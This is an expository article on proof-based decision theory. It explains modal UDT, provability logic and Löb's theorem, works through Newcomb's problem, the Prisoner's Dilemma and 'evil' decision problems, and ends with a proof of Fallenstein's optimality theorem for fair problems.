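# Agents that do at least as well as any rival whose choice and payoff they can prove

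## What is an agent that chooses by searching for proofs?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. In proof-based decision theory, a small branch of the subject, the agent is a computer program and its surroundings are a larger program that contains it. The agent chooses by looking for formal proofs of statements like "if I take this action, that outcome follows". Researchers in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed most of this theory between about 2011 and 2015. They mainly wanted to define exactly what it means to choose well when other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a copy of the agent, depend on the agent's own reasoning. Producing a usable program mattered less to them.

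In late 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, proved a theorem about these agents, following a suggestion by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. The theorem applies to fair problems, where the payoff depends only on the action. On such a problem, the agent does at least as well as any rival decision procedure whose action and payoff its proof system can prove. Stating this precisely takes some logic, nearly all of it about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

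### A program inside a program

The usual first example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the player will take the second box and leave the first. The player then takes either the second box alone or both. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, turned the story into a program along these lines:

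```
U():
    box 1 holds 1,000
    box 2 holds 1,000,000 if A() = 1, and otherwise 0
    if A() = 1, return the contents of box 2
    otherwise, return the contents of both boxes
```

Here U is the universe and A is the agent. A() = 1 means taking one box and A() = 2 means taking both. U calls A twice, once to make the prediction and once to determine the agent's actual choice. A is deterministic, so both calls return the same value and only two of the four conceivable payoffs can occur. An agent that takes one box gets 1,000,000, and an agent that takes both gets 1,000.

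Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, holds the prediction fixed while it varies the action, so two boxes always contain $1,000 more than one. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the causal reasoner and its copy both defect and get 1 each. Many decision theorists accept this as the rational result. Soares and Fallenstein object that the two programs' actions cannot differ, and that an agent should consider what follows if its *algorithm* has a certain output, wherever in the world that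 algorithm runs. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at this idea, which is one of the main ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT).

The agent cannot work out what follows from a choice by running U. The universe calls the agent, so if the agent called the universe, neither call would ever return. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the same infinite regress between two players that simulate each other. Proof-based decision theory therefore lets the universe run the agent, but the agent may only reason about the universe's source code. The agent also has its own source code, through a programming trick called quining, which lets a program refer to its own complete text. In Newcomb's problem the reasoning is short and doesn't depend on how A works. If A() = 1, the second line puts a million in box 2, and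 the next line returns it.

A less obvious difficulty is that the agent could reject a good action because of a spurious proof. A deterministic agent takes only one of its actions. If it does not take action 2, any statement of the form "if A() = 2, then ..." has a false premise, which makes the statement true in ordinary logic whatever its conclusion. A spurious proof is a proof of such a statement.

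Slepnev's 2011 agent has a rule to prevent this. It consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a program will stop. With one, the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof in some formal system S, and it proceeds as follows:

1. If S proves that A() is not a, for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
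3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1, called the chicken rule, makes the agent do whatever S proves it will not do. The argument that the agent takes one box relies on this rule. S proves from the text of U alone that A() = 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. If S also proved a wrong payoff, say that A() = 1 implies 42, it could combine this with the correct payoff to prove that A() is not 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if S proves only truths, so the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

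Slepnev credited the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. In a comment on the December 2011 post, Nesov dated his explicit version of the chicken rule to April of that year and said he had pointed out only days earlier that an oracle makes the result much cleaner. Older versions cut off the proof search at a fixed length, which Slepnev disliked because the limit was a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe program determined. In 2014 Slepnev recast the model in a logic of provability, and Fallenstein's theorem is about that version.

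### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. It has a few rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction. For example, it proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Numbers can also encode texts, programs and the steps of a computation, so "A() = 1" can be written as a statement about numbers, even when A uses a halting oracle.

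A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which only rules out contradictions. For example, adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA gives a system that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

Proofs are texts, so they have code numbers as well, and "some number encodes a proof of X in PA" is itself a sentence of arithmetic. We abbreviate it as □X, read "it is provable in PA that X". For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ stands for a fixed truth. Then □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

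If PA proves X, then it also proves □X. PA proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, then so is Y, in symbols □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). It also proves □X → □□X, which says that whatever is provable is provably provable. But PA usually cannot prove □X → X. Every instance of □X → X is true because PA is sound, but PA cannot prove its own soundness in general.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the best-known case: if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. The limit affects proofs about even very simple agents, such as DefectBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe as a program that defects against everyone. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that *PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates*, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1, which is PA with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom, does prove that PA has no such proof. The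 same obstacle arises whenever someone tries to predict, from inside PA, an agent that bases its choice on the absence of a proof.

Löb's theorem settles how far PA can trust itself in general. If PA proves □X → X, then PA already proves X. Martin Löb published it in 1955, in answer to a question of Leon Henkin's about sentences that assert their own provability, and the answer is that PA proves them all. The argument, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, runs like this:

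1. Suppose PA proves □X → X. By Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences, there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → X).
2. PA reasons: suppose □B. Then □(□B → X), by the equivalence. Also □□B, since provable things are provably provable. Combining the two gives □X. So PA proves □B → □X.
3. With the supposition in step 1, PA gets □B → X. But that is equivalent to B, so PA has proved B.
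4. Since PA has proved B, it also proves □B, and with □B → X it proves X.

Substituting ⊥ for X gives Gödel's theorem. The statement that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥, is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem often helps such agents. Barasz and colleagues define FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates with itself, although mutual defection also looks coherent at first sight. To see why, let X be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, □X → X, and PA can prove this from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, so both copies cooperate.

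Two FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs. If X and Y are the statements that the first and the second FairBot cooperate, their definitions give □X → Y and □Y → X, hence □(X ∧ Y) → (X ∧ Y), so by Löb's theorem again, both cooperate. Older constructions achieved cooperation by checking whether the opponent's source code was identical, which fails if the same strategy is written differently. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, explains that the institute is interested in the theorem because it is a basic example of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

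### Provability logic and its fixed points

Working directly with coded proofs is laborious. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is simpler because its formulas contain only propositional variables, the usual connectives and the box. GL adds the axioms □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y) and □(□X → X) → □X to ordinary propositional logic. The second is the formal version of Löb's theorem. GL's two rules allow us to infer Y from X and X → Y, and to infer □X once GL has proved X.

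Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that these axioms are complete. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. As Fallenstein stresses in *A primer on provability logic* (2014), this means nobody has to memorise the axioms, because we can show that GL proves a formula by arguing that PA proves every sentence of that form. It also follows that if GL proves two formulas equivalent, either can replace the other anywhere, including inside boxes.

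An agent's action depends on what is provable about that action, so its definition is circular. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, shows that this circularity is harmless. A formula F(p) is "modalized" in p if the variable p occurs only inside boxes. For any such F, an algorithm finds a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ F(B), and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

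The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example F(p) = ¬□p, the Gödel sentence "I am not provable", whose solution is ¬□⊥. For Henkin's sentence, F(p) = □p, the solution is ⊤. The theorem requires every p in F(p) to be inside a box, because otherwise one could write p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution, or p ↔ p, which every formula solves. The theorem also covers several formulas that refer to one another, and an agent with more than two actions needs this version.

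### Evaluating formulas level by level

We can calculate by hand with formulas that have no variables, called closed formulas. We give each formula a truth value at each world level, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. ⊥ is false at every level, and the connectives follow their ordinary truth tables within a level. □X is true at a level when X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every formula of the form □X is true there, even □⊥.

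| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

PA proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every level of the table, and the formula is true exactly when it holds at all high enough levels. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ fails at level 0 and holds from level 1 on, so it is true but PA can't prove it. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, which expresses Gödel's second theorem, holds at every level, so PA proves that theorem about itself.

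Level 0 represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. PA is actually consistent, but it cannot prove that it is, so it cannot prove any formula that fails at level 0.

The rule for provability holds mainly because of a theorem Krister Segerberg proved in 1971. It says that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold throughout all finite branching structures in which every chain of points leading up from a point is finite and no point leads to itself. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023) checked the completeness proof by computer in *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*. When a formula has no variables, its value at a point depends only on the length of the longest chain starting from that point, so a single ladder of levels can replace all the branching structures.

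The rule for truth follows by building formulas up from their parts. The value of a closed formula eventually settles, because □X can change only once, from true to false, just above the first level where X fails. (*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the same fact about agents, that a modal agent's behaviour on such a ladder is eventually constant whatever the other player does.) The settled value is also the correct one. ⊥ is false at high levels and false in fact, and the connectives preserve this match. □X holds at arbitrarily high levels only if X holds at every level, which by the first rule is equivalent to PA proving X, and this is what □X means.

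The method quickly determines what FairBot does against itself. Its behaviour satisfies p ↔ □p, where p means "FairBot cooperates". At level 0, □p is true, so p is true. At level 1, □p is true because p held at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates. The bots do not settle on mutual defection because every box is true at level 0, and FairBot cooperates when its box is true.

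For stronger systems, the only adjustment is to ignore the lowest levels. PA+n is PA with the additional axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. This axiom is false below level n and true from level n upward, so PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every level from n upward.

### Universes and agents as formulas

With these tools a decision problem becomes a list of formulas. Call such a list provably exclusive and exhaustive if GL proves that exactly one formula on it is true. Fallenstein's definitions all use lists of this kind:

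- A *modal universe* is a list of closed formulas U₁, ..., Uₙ, where U₁ asserts that the best outcome occurs, U₂ the second best, and so on down.
- A *modal agent* is a list of closed formulas A₁, ..., Aₘ, where Aᵢ asserts that the agent takes action i.
- A *decision problem* is a universe with a slot for an agent: formulas P₁(a), ..., Pₙ(a), where a stands for the variables a₁, ..., aₘ that describe the agent's action.
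- A *decision theory* is an agent with a slot for a universe: formulas T₁(u), ..., Tₘ(u), where u stands for u₁, ..., uₙ and each of these variables occurs only inside boxes.

Newcomb's problem has four conceivable outcomes, from best to worst: 1,001,000; 1,000,000; 1,000; and 0. The best requires the predictor's call to return 1 and the player's call to return something else. That condition is a₁ ∧ ¬a₁, which is equivalent to ⊥. The worst is impossible for the same reason. The list is therefore P₁ = ⊥, P₂ = a₁, P₃ = ¬a₁ and P₄ = ⊥. The problem is fair, or "extensional", because any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

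The difference between the last two definitions expresses the earlier regress in logical form. A universe may run its agent, so a₁ can appear outside a box. The agent may only prove things about its universe, so any reference it makes to u must be inside one. Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the requirement this way. The requirement also guarantees that every combination of theory and problem has an answer. When the problem is substituted into the theory, every mention of the agent's action ends up inside a box. The fixed-point theorem then gives a list A, unique up to provable equivalence, with A ↔ T(P(A)), and the outcome is U = P(A). If an agent could use the outcome directly, it could be defined to take both boxes exactly when the universe pays a million, which would give the contradiction a₁ ↔ ¬a₁.

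### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the decision theory that Fallenstein's theorem is about. As an algorithm it is very short:

```
for each outcome j, from the best to the worst:
    for each action i, from the first to the last:
        if PA proves "Aᵢ → Uⱼ", take action i and stop
if the search finds nothing, take action 1
```

Modal UDT first checks whether any action provably leads to the best outcome, then whether any leads to the second best, and so on, stopping at the first success. If several actions provably lead to the same outcome, it takes the one that comes first in the order of actions. The last line makes action 1 the default, so an agent whose proof system is too weak to establish the consequences of any action takes action 1, however bad it is. For i other than 1, "modal UDT takes action i" means that some □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true and every box earlier in the search is false. The agent's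 own action appears in this formula too, but only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem also resolves this circularity.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* gives the simplest example, in which the agent gets 10 if it takes the first of two actions and 5 otherwise. The top outcome U₁ is then equivalent to A₁, so the agent first checks whether PA proves A₁ → A₁. It does, so the agent takes the first action. This holds at every level, so PA proves which action the agent takes.

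Newcomb's problem with all four outcomes on the list is more instructive. The first question, whether A₁ provably leads to 1,001,000, is □(A₁ → ⊥), which amounts to □¬A₁. The second is □¬A₂. The third asks whether A₁ provably leads to 1,000,000, and since U₂ is equivalent to A₁, the answer is always yes. The search never gets past the third question. What happens at each level depends only on the levels below it:

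| Level | □¬A₁ | □¬A₂ | □(A₁ → U₂) | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | false | true | true | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 and up | false | false | true | 1 | 1,000,000 |

At level 0 every statement of the form □φ is true, so the agent stops at the first question and takes one box. At level 1 the second question succeeds, because ¬A₁ is false at level 0 but ¬A₂ is true there, and the agent takes both boxes. From level 2 on, each action has occurred at some lower level, so the first two questions fail and the third decides. What modal UDT actually does is what it does at high levels, so it takes one box and gets the million. PA cannot prove this because the agent takes both boxes at level 1, but PA+2 can because it excludes levels 0 and 1.

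The odd behaviour at the two lowest levels is the 2011 chicken rule in another form. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since a false premise implies anything, and the agent would have a reason to take it. Slepnev's original agent needed a separate first step for this, while modal UDT gets the same effect by starting its search at the top of the list. The listing of outcomes matters for the same reason. If we leave the two impossible payoffs out of Newcomb's problem, the agent first checks whether PA proves A₁ → A₁, as in the universe that pays 10 or 5. The agent still takes one box, but now PA proves that it does.

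The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs has the same formulas under different names. The payoffs 3 and 0 require the two programs to act differently, so the formulas for both are ⊥. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. Soares and Fallenstein go through the search here. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, so it moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperation leads to it, and cooperates. It gets 2 where the causal reasoner gets 1, although it gives no weight to the other program's payoff.

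A program that searches through all proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it never stops, and the agent never reaches its next question. As a general algorithm, modal UDT therefore needs an oracle for provability. Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable because modal UDT is meant to define what choosing the best action is. Problems made of modal formulas don't require the oracle, because provability in GL is decidable. The general decision procedure is slow in the worst case (the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method is unlikely to exist), but the formulas that describe small decision problems are short, and the table above took a few lines. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes how modal agents play against each other, and Fallenstein and Soares later extended it to modal UDT.

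## Why can no agent be the best on every fair problem?

A universe can be set up to punish one kind of agent. So although modal UDT is meant to define what choosing well is, no theorem can show that it does at least as well as every other agent in every universe. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which the user drnickbone posted on the web forum LessWrong in 2012, gives a version of Newcomb's problem called Discrimination. The predictor leaves the second box empty if it detects that the player runs timeless decision theory (TDT), a theory of Yudkowsky's closely related to UDT. For everyone else it puts in $1,000,000. TDT agents do badly here, but this isn't evidence against TDT, because anyone can write a similar universe against any other theory.

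The natural remedy is to count only fair problems, but no agent is the best on all of those either.

### Fairness as a formula

Fallenstein's definition of fairness compares two agents in the same decision problem P. Let a and b be the lists of formulas that describe their actions. The problem is extensional if

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a ↔ b is short for (a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ ... ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ), and P(a) ↔ P(b) is short for the same kind of conjunction over the outcomes. The formula means that if the agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. The problem is *provably* extensional if GL proves the formula. Such a problem amounts to a payoff table with one outcome for each action, although the entries may be hard to work out.

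Many problems pass the test automatically. In Newcomb's problem, the formula for the million is a₁ and the one for the thousand is ¬a₁. If a₁ and b₁ have the same truth value, then replacing a₁ with b₁ doesn't change the truth value of either formula. This is a propositional tautology, so GL proves it. The same argument works for any problem in which no action variable occurs inside a box. Such a problem can still contain boxes, because a box without action variables has the same truth value whichever agent is playing.

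Two agents that take the same action can get different outcomes when an action variable is inside a box. Suppose a predictor pays an agent exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1, so the formula for the good outcome is □a₁. One agent always takes action 1, so its formula for that action is ⊤. Another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, so its formula is ¬□⊥. PA is in fact consistent, so both agents take action 1. But PA proves this only of the constant agent, so the predictor pays only that one. The rule for swapping equivalent formulas inside a box doesn't help, because GL cannot prove that ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are equivalent, even though they are.

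So a predictor that runs the agent counts as fair, but one that looks for proofs about the agent may not, even if both always predict correctly.

### drnickbone's two problems

In drnickbone's first problem, the predictor announces that it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem before the player came in. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only one box, and nothing if it took both.

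A TDT agent reasons that its choice and the simulated agent's must be the same, so it takes one box, as in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent also took one box, so the second box is full, and a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Yet the contents are the same for every player, so the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes.

A TDT agent that foresaw this could not avoid it by rewriting itself as a causal decision theorist. The simulated agent would also rewrite itself and take both boxes, so the second box would be empty.

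One reader objected that this is Discrimination in disguise. TDT-prime, a program that differs from TDT only in some irrelevant detail, can notice that it is not the simulated program and safely take both boxes, so the reader argued that the problem penalises TDT for being TDT. In the comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone accepted that variants could separate themselves from TDT in this way, but replied that variants that treat their choices as unconnected might stop cooperating with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each variant would also still face its own version of the problem, in which the predictor simulates exactly that variant. The reader is right that the problem refers to a particular theory, but it does so only to determine what goes in the boxes. Its rules don't depend on which program is playing, so it passes the test of extensionality.

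The other problem has ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. The TDT agent can do no better than pick each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and the agent finds it one time in ten. Anyone else can work this out and open box 1.

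The ten-box version shows that randomising does not remove the difficulty. Christiano at first suggested that it would, if the universe could not observe the randomising, and Fallenstein replied with this version. With N boxes, the simulated theory picks its least likely box with a probability of at most 1/N, so adding boxes can make its chance of winning as small as one likes.

### The formal version

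Some readers doubted that drnickbone's story was even coherent, since the predictor has to simulate a problem that includes the result of the simulation. Fallenstein's version, from late 2014, settles this for modal decision theories. Take any such theory T, with at least two actions and two outcomes. We want a universe that works out what T would do in that very universe. It then gives the second-best outcome to agents that do the same as T and the best outcome to agents that do anything else. The construction has three steps:

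1. Write a template F(a, b) with a slot a for the actual agent's action and a slot b for T's action. The best outcome is F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b), the second best is F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b), and any further outcomes are ⊥.
2. Put the same list in both slots and apply T to the result. T mentions its universe only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem supplies a list of closed formulas B with B ↔ T(F(B, B)).
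3. Let the decision problem be P(a) = F(a, B).

To find what T does on P, we need the list A that satisfies A ↔ T(P(A)), which is the same as A ↔ T(F(A, B)). B satisfies this by step 2, and all solutions are provably equivalent, so T does what B describes and gets the second-best outcome. P is provably extensional because a occurs only outside boxes and B, though it may contain many boxes, contains no action variable. Fallenstein calls P an "evil" problem for T.

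T takes some definite action on P. If that is action 1, then a theory that takes action 2 in every universe gets the best outcome. This constant theory does badly in general and fails on any problem that rewards action 1. But T was arbitrary, so every modal decision theory, including modal UDT, does worse than some rival on some provably fair problem.

We can calculate how modal UDT loses when there are two actions and two outcomes. PA can prove that the agent's action agrees with B, so when the agent reasons about itself, the best outcome is equivalent to ⊥ and the second best to ⊤. The agent's first two questions are therefore the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the answer to the third, whether action 1 leads to the second-best outcome, is always yes. So its actions match those in Newcomb's problem level by level. In reality it takes action 1 and loses, while a different agent that took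 action 2 would have won.

### Losing to another agent and choosing wrongly

Modal UDT and TDT each do worse than some other agent on these problems, but neither would have done better by choosing differently. If modal UDT had been a program that takes action 2 here, B would have described action 2 as well, and the agent would still have received the second-best outcome. The TDT agent facing two boxes would have done worse by switching, because if TDT recommended taking both, its followers would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

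Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes between asking whether another agent would have done better and asking whether a different action by the same agent would have led to a better outcome. The optimality results for modal UDT use the comparison with other agents. Fallenstein writes that this question is easier to analyse, but that the other seems to be the one we really care about. When the philosopher Kenny Easwaran visited MIRI for two days, the group considered both questions on the first morning and chose the easier one for practical reasons. To their surprise, they soon had the first version of the optimality result.

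An agent can do better than its rival and still do much worse than it could have done, as a variant from the discussion of drnickbone's post shows. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal decision theorist or a TDT agent, and fills the second box if the simulated agent takes one box. TDT agents take one box and get $500,000 on average. Causal decision theorists take both and average $501,000, because they collect the extra $1,000. But if causal decision theory recommended taking one box, both simulations would lead to a full box and its followers would get $1,000,000.

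### Has the winner thought better, or only longer?

In his reply to Fallenstein, Christiano called evil problems a computational trick rather than evidence of a fault in the losing theory. He argued that the causal decision theorist has to work out what the UDT agent does, which takes strictly more thinking than the UDT agent did. The question is slightly too hard for the UDT agent, while its rival may think for as long as it likes. An agent with ten years to think will lose to one with eleven on some problems, and that is no reason to blame its decision theory. Christiano added that the UDT agent would do as well as its rival if someone told it what the rival had decided.

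Extra thinking cannot explain every rival's win. In the ten-box problem, a rival that reasons its way to box 1 does have to go through the simulated agent's reasoning first, but an agent that always opens box 1 also gets the million without thinking at all. In the two-box problem, the causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever it believes about their contents.

The claim about being told also needs repair, and modal UDT's own evil problem shows where. Consider two rivals, one that always takes action 2 and one that takes whichever action B says modal UDT does not take:

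| Level | Modal UDT | Always takes action 2 | Does the opposite of modal UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, second best | action 2, best | action 2, best |
| 1 | action 2, second best | action 2, second best | action 1, best |
| 2 and up | action 1, second best | action 2, best | action 2, best |

To copy a winning rival, modal UDT would need PA to prove both which action the rival takes and that the rival gets the best outcome. For the constant rival, PA proves only which action it takes, because the claim that it gets the best outcome fails at level 1. For the contrary rival, PA proves only that it gets the best outcome.

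Telling the agent the contrary rival's decision helps. If the agent learns that this rival took action 2, it can infer that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and take it. Telling it the constant rival's decision adds nothing, because it could already prove that decision. The agent would also need to know the payoff. Christiano's remark is right about rivals whose choices carry information, but for other rivals the standard has to include the payoff as well as the action.

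Christiano raised a harder case in a follow-up. Suppose the predictor simulates a UDT agent that has been told that the causal decision theorist takes both boxes, and fills the second box if this simulated agent takes only one. A real UDT agent with the same information makes the same choice as its simulation, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. It still does worse than the causal decision theorist, who gets $1,001,000, even though it knows its rival's decision.

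Nobody can truthfully tell this agent the rival's payoff. Suppose the agent, and hence also its simulation, has learned that the rival gets $1,001,000. That can only be true if the second box is full, so the agent concludes that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and takes both. Its simulation does the same, which leaves the second box empty, so the rival gets only $1,000 and the information was false. A standard that requires the agent to have true information about both the action and the payoff therefore guarantees nothing here.

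### As good as any rival the agent can know about

Evil problems show that no agent can meet the original goal of doing at least as well as every rival on every fair problem. Christiano's replacement goal compares the agent only with rivals whose action and outcome the agent's proof system can prove. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein proves that modal UDT meets this goal on every provably extensional problem, as long as what the proof system proves is true.

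The new standard still covers all fair problems, including evil ones, but which rivals count depends on both the problem and the agent's proof system. On the evil problem in the table, the standard doesn't require an agent that searches for proofs in PA to match either rival. PA+2 ignores levels 0 and 1, so it proves both rivals' actions and payoffs. A version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2 therefore takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But that version has its own evil problem, on which it loses to rivals that PA+2 cannot fully predict.

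## What exactly is guaranteed, and why does it hold?

Barasz and colleagues ended their January 2014 paper with a list of open problems, the first of which was whether agents of their kind have a natural definition of optimality that is neither trivial nor impossible to meet. Fallenstein's two theorems give an answer for a single agent facing a fair problem. The earlier one, which we can call the existence theorem, shows that on every such problem some version of modal UDT gets the best possible outcome. Fallenstein posted it on 15 November 2014, according to the list of follow-ups to *A primer on provability logic*. Christiano then suggested a stronger statement in a comment, and this became the matching guarantee.

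### An agent with an extra axiom

Both theorems concern a version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA plus one extra axiom φ, which must be a closed formula of GL, such as ¬□⊥. Several axioms can be joined with "and" to form a single φ.

The box still refers to PA alone, but it can express provability in the larger system too. PA+φ proves a statement X exactly when PA proves φ → X, a basic fact of logic known as the deduction theorem. The agent's search therefore changes in only one place. It used to check whether □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true, and it now checks

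□(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)).

Every mention of the agent's action is still inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem still applies and gives the agent a definite action on every decision problem. Setting φ to ⊤ gives back the original agent, and setting it to ¬□⊥ gives an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1.

### The existence theorem

By the existence theorem, for every provably extensional decision problem P, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT with PA+φ gets the best outcome that any agent can get on P.

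One formula that works is the payoff table of the problem. Write c(i) for the agent that always takes action i. Its list of formulas has ⊤ in place i and ⊥ everywhere else. If we put c(i) into the slot in P, we get a list of closed formulas of which exactly one is true, and that one tells us which outcome action i yields. Call this outcome f(i). Then φ is the conjunction of the true entries, one for each of the m actions:

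φ = P_f(1)(c(1)) ∧ P_f(2)(c(2)) ∧ ... ∧ P_f(m)(c(m)).

In Newcomb's problem this axiom adds nothing, because PA already proves both the entry for one-boxing, ⊤, and the entry for two-boxing, ¬⊥. Modal UDT gets the million with plain PA.

The evil problem for modal UDT with plain PA rewards players for acting differently from that agent. With two actions and two outcomes, both entries of the table are equivalent to B₁, the statement that the PA version takes action 1. B₁ is true, but PA doesn't prove it. With B₁ as its axiom, modal UDT takes action 2 and wins, as the PA+2 version does.

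In the theorem, φ depends on the problem. No single φ works for all problems, because for every φ there is an evil problem for modal UDT with PA+φ.

It is tempting to dismiss this theorem as trivial. We hand the agent a list of the right answers, and the agent picks the best one. The objection is partly right, because the theorem tells nobody how to find φ. But an agent can have a correct payoff table and still choose badly because of a spurious proof. Suppose action 1 pays $10 and action 2 pays $5, which PA can prove from the definition of the universe. Now take an agent with this rule:

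```
if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get $0", take action 2
otherwise, take action 1
```

The agent takes the better action, action 1, unless it finds a proof that doing so pays $0. Nothing in this universe pays $0, so "if I take action 1, I get $0" is equivalent to "I do not take action 1", which is A₂. The rule therefore amounts to A₂ ↔ □A₂. This makes A₂ Henkin's sentence, which PA proves by Löb's theorem. So PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0, and the agent takes the $5 even though its proof system is sound and contains the whole payoff table. The existence theorem is worth proving because modal UDT never loses money in this way.

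### The matching guarantee

The payoff table is a strong assumption. Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces it with two facts about a rival, its choice and its payoff.

Let P be a provably extensional decision problem and T any modal decision theory. Let r be the action T takes on P, and s the outcome it gets. If φ is true, and PA+φ proves that T takes action r on P and gets outcome s, then modal UDT with PA+φ gets outcome s or a better one on P.

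Each agent faces P alone, and we then compare only how their outcomes rank. In Fallenstein's definitions, equally good outcomes share one place in the ranking, so "at least as well" means the same place or a higher one. Modal UDT need not take the same action as the rival to do at least as well.

A suitable φ exists for every rival, because "T takes action r and gets outcome s" is a true closed formula and could serve as the axiom. This does not settle which version of modal UDT is strong enough without an axiom tailored to the rival.

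### The proof

R is the list of formulas that describes the rival's action on P, and V is the list that describes its outcome, so V ↔ P(R). A and U are the corresponding lists for modal UDT, so U ↔ P(A). PA proves both equivalences, since they only restate which problem each agent faces. By assumption, PA+φ proves Rᵣ and Vₛ.

1. **From the rival to the action.** PA can prove that exactly one formula in R is true. So PA+φ, which proves Rᵣ, also proves that R agrees with c(r), the agent that always takes action r. Because P is provably extensional, agents that take the same action get the same outcome, and PA+φ can use this fact. It therefore proves Pₛ(c(r)), which means that action r yields outcome s.
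2. **From the action to modal UDT.** PA+φ now reasons about modal UDT under the supposition Aᵣ. If modal UDT takes action r, then A agrees with c(r), and by extensionality again U agrees with P(c(r)). With the result of step 1, this gives outcome s. So PA+φ proves Aᵣ → Uₛ.
3. **The search stops in time.** "Does PA+φ prove Aᵣ → Uₛ?" is one of the things modal UDT checks, and we have just seen that the answer is yes. The search therefore stops there, if it hasn't already stopped. Let j be the outcome and i the action at which it stops. Since the search runs through the outcomes from best to worst, j is either s or something better.
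4. **The proof it found is true.** The agent stopped because PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ. Everything PA+φ proves is true, because PA is sound and φ is true, so Aᵢ → Uⱼ is true. The agent takes action i, so Aᵢ is true as well. Hence Uⱼ is true, and the agent gets an outcome at least as good as s. ∎

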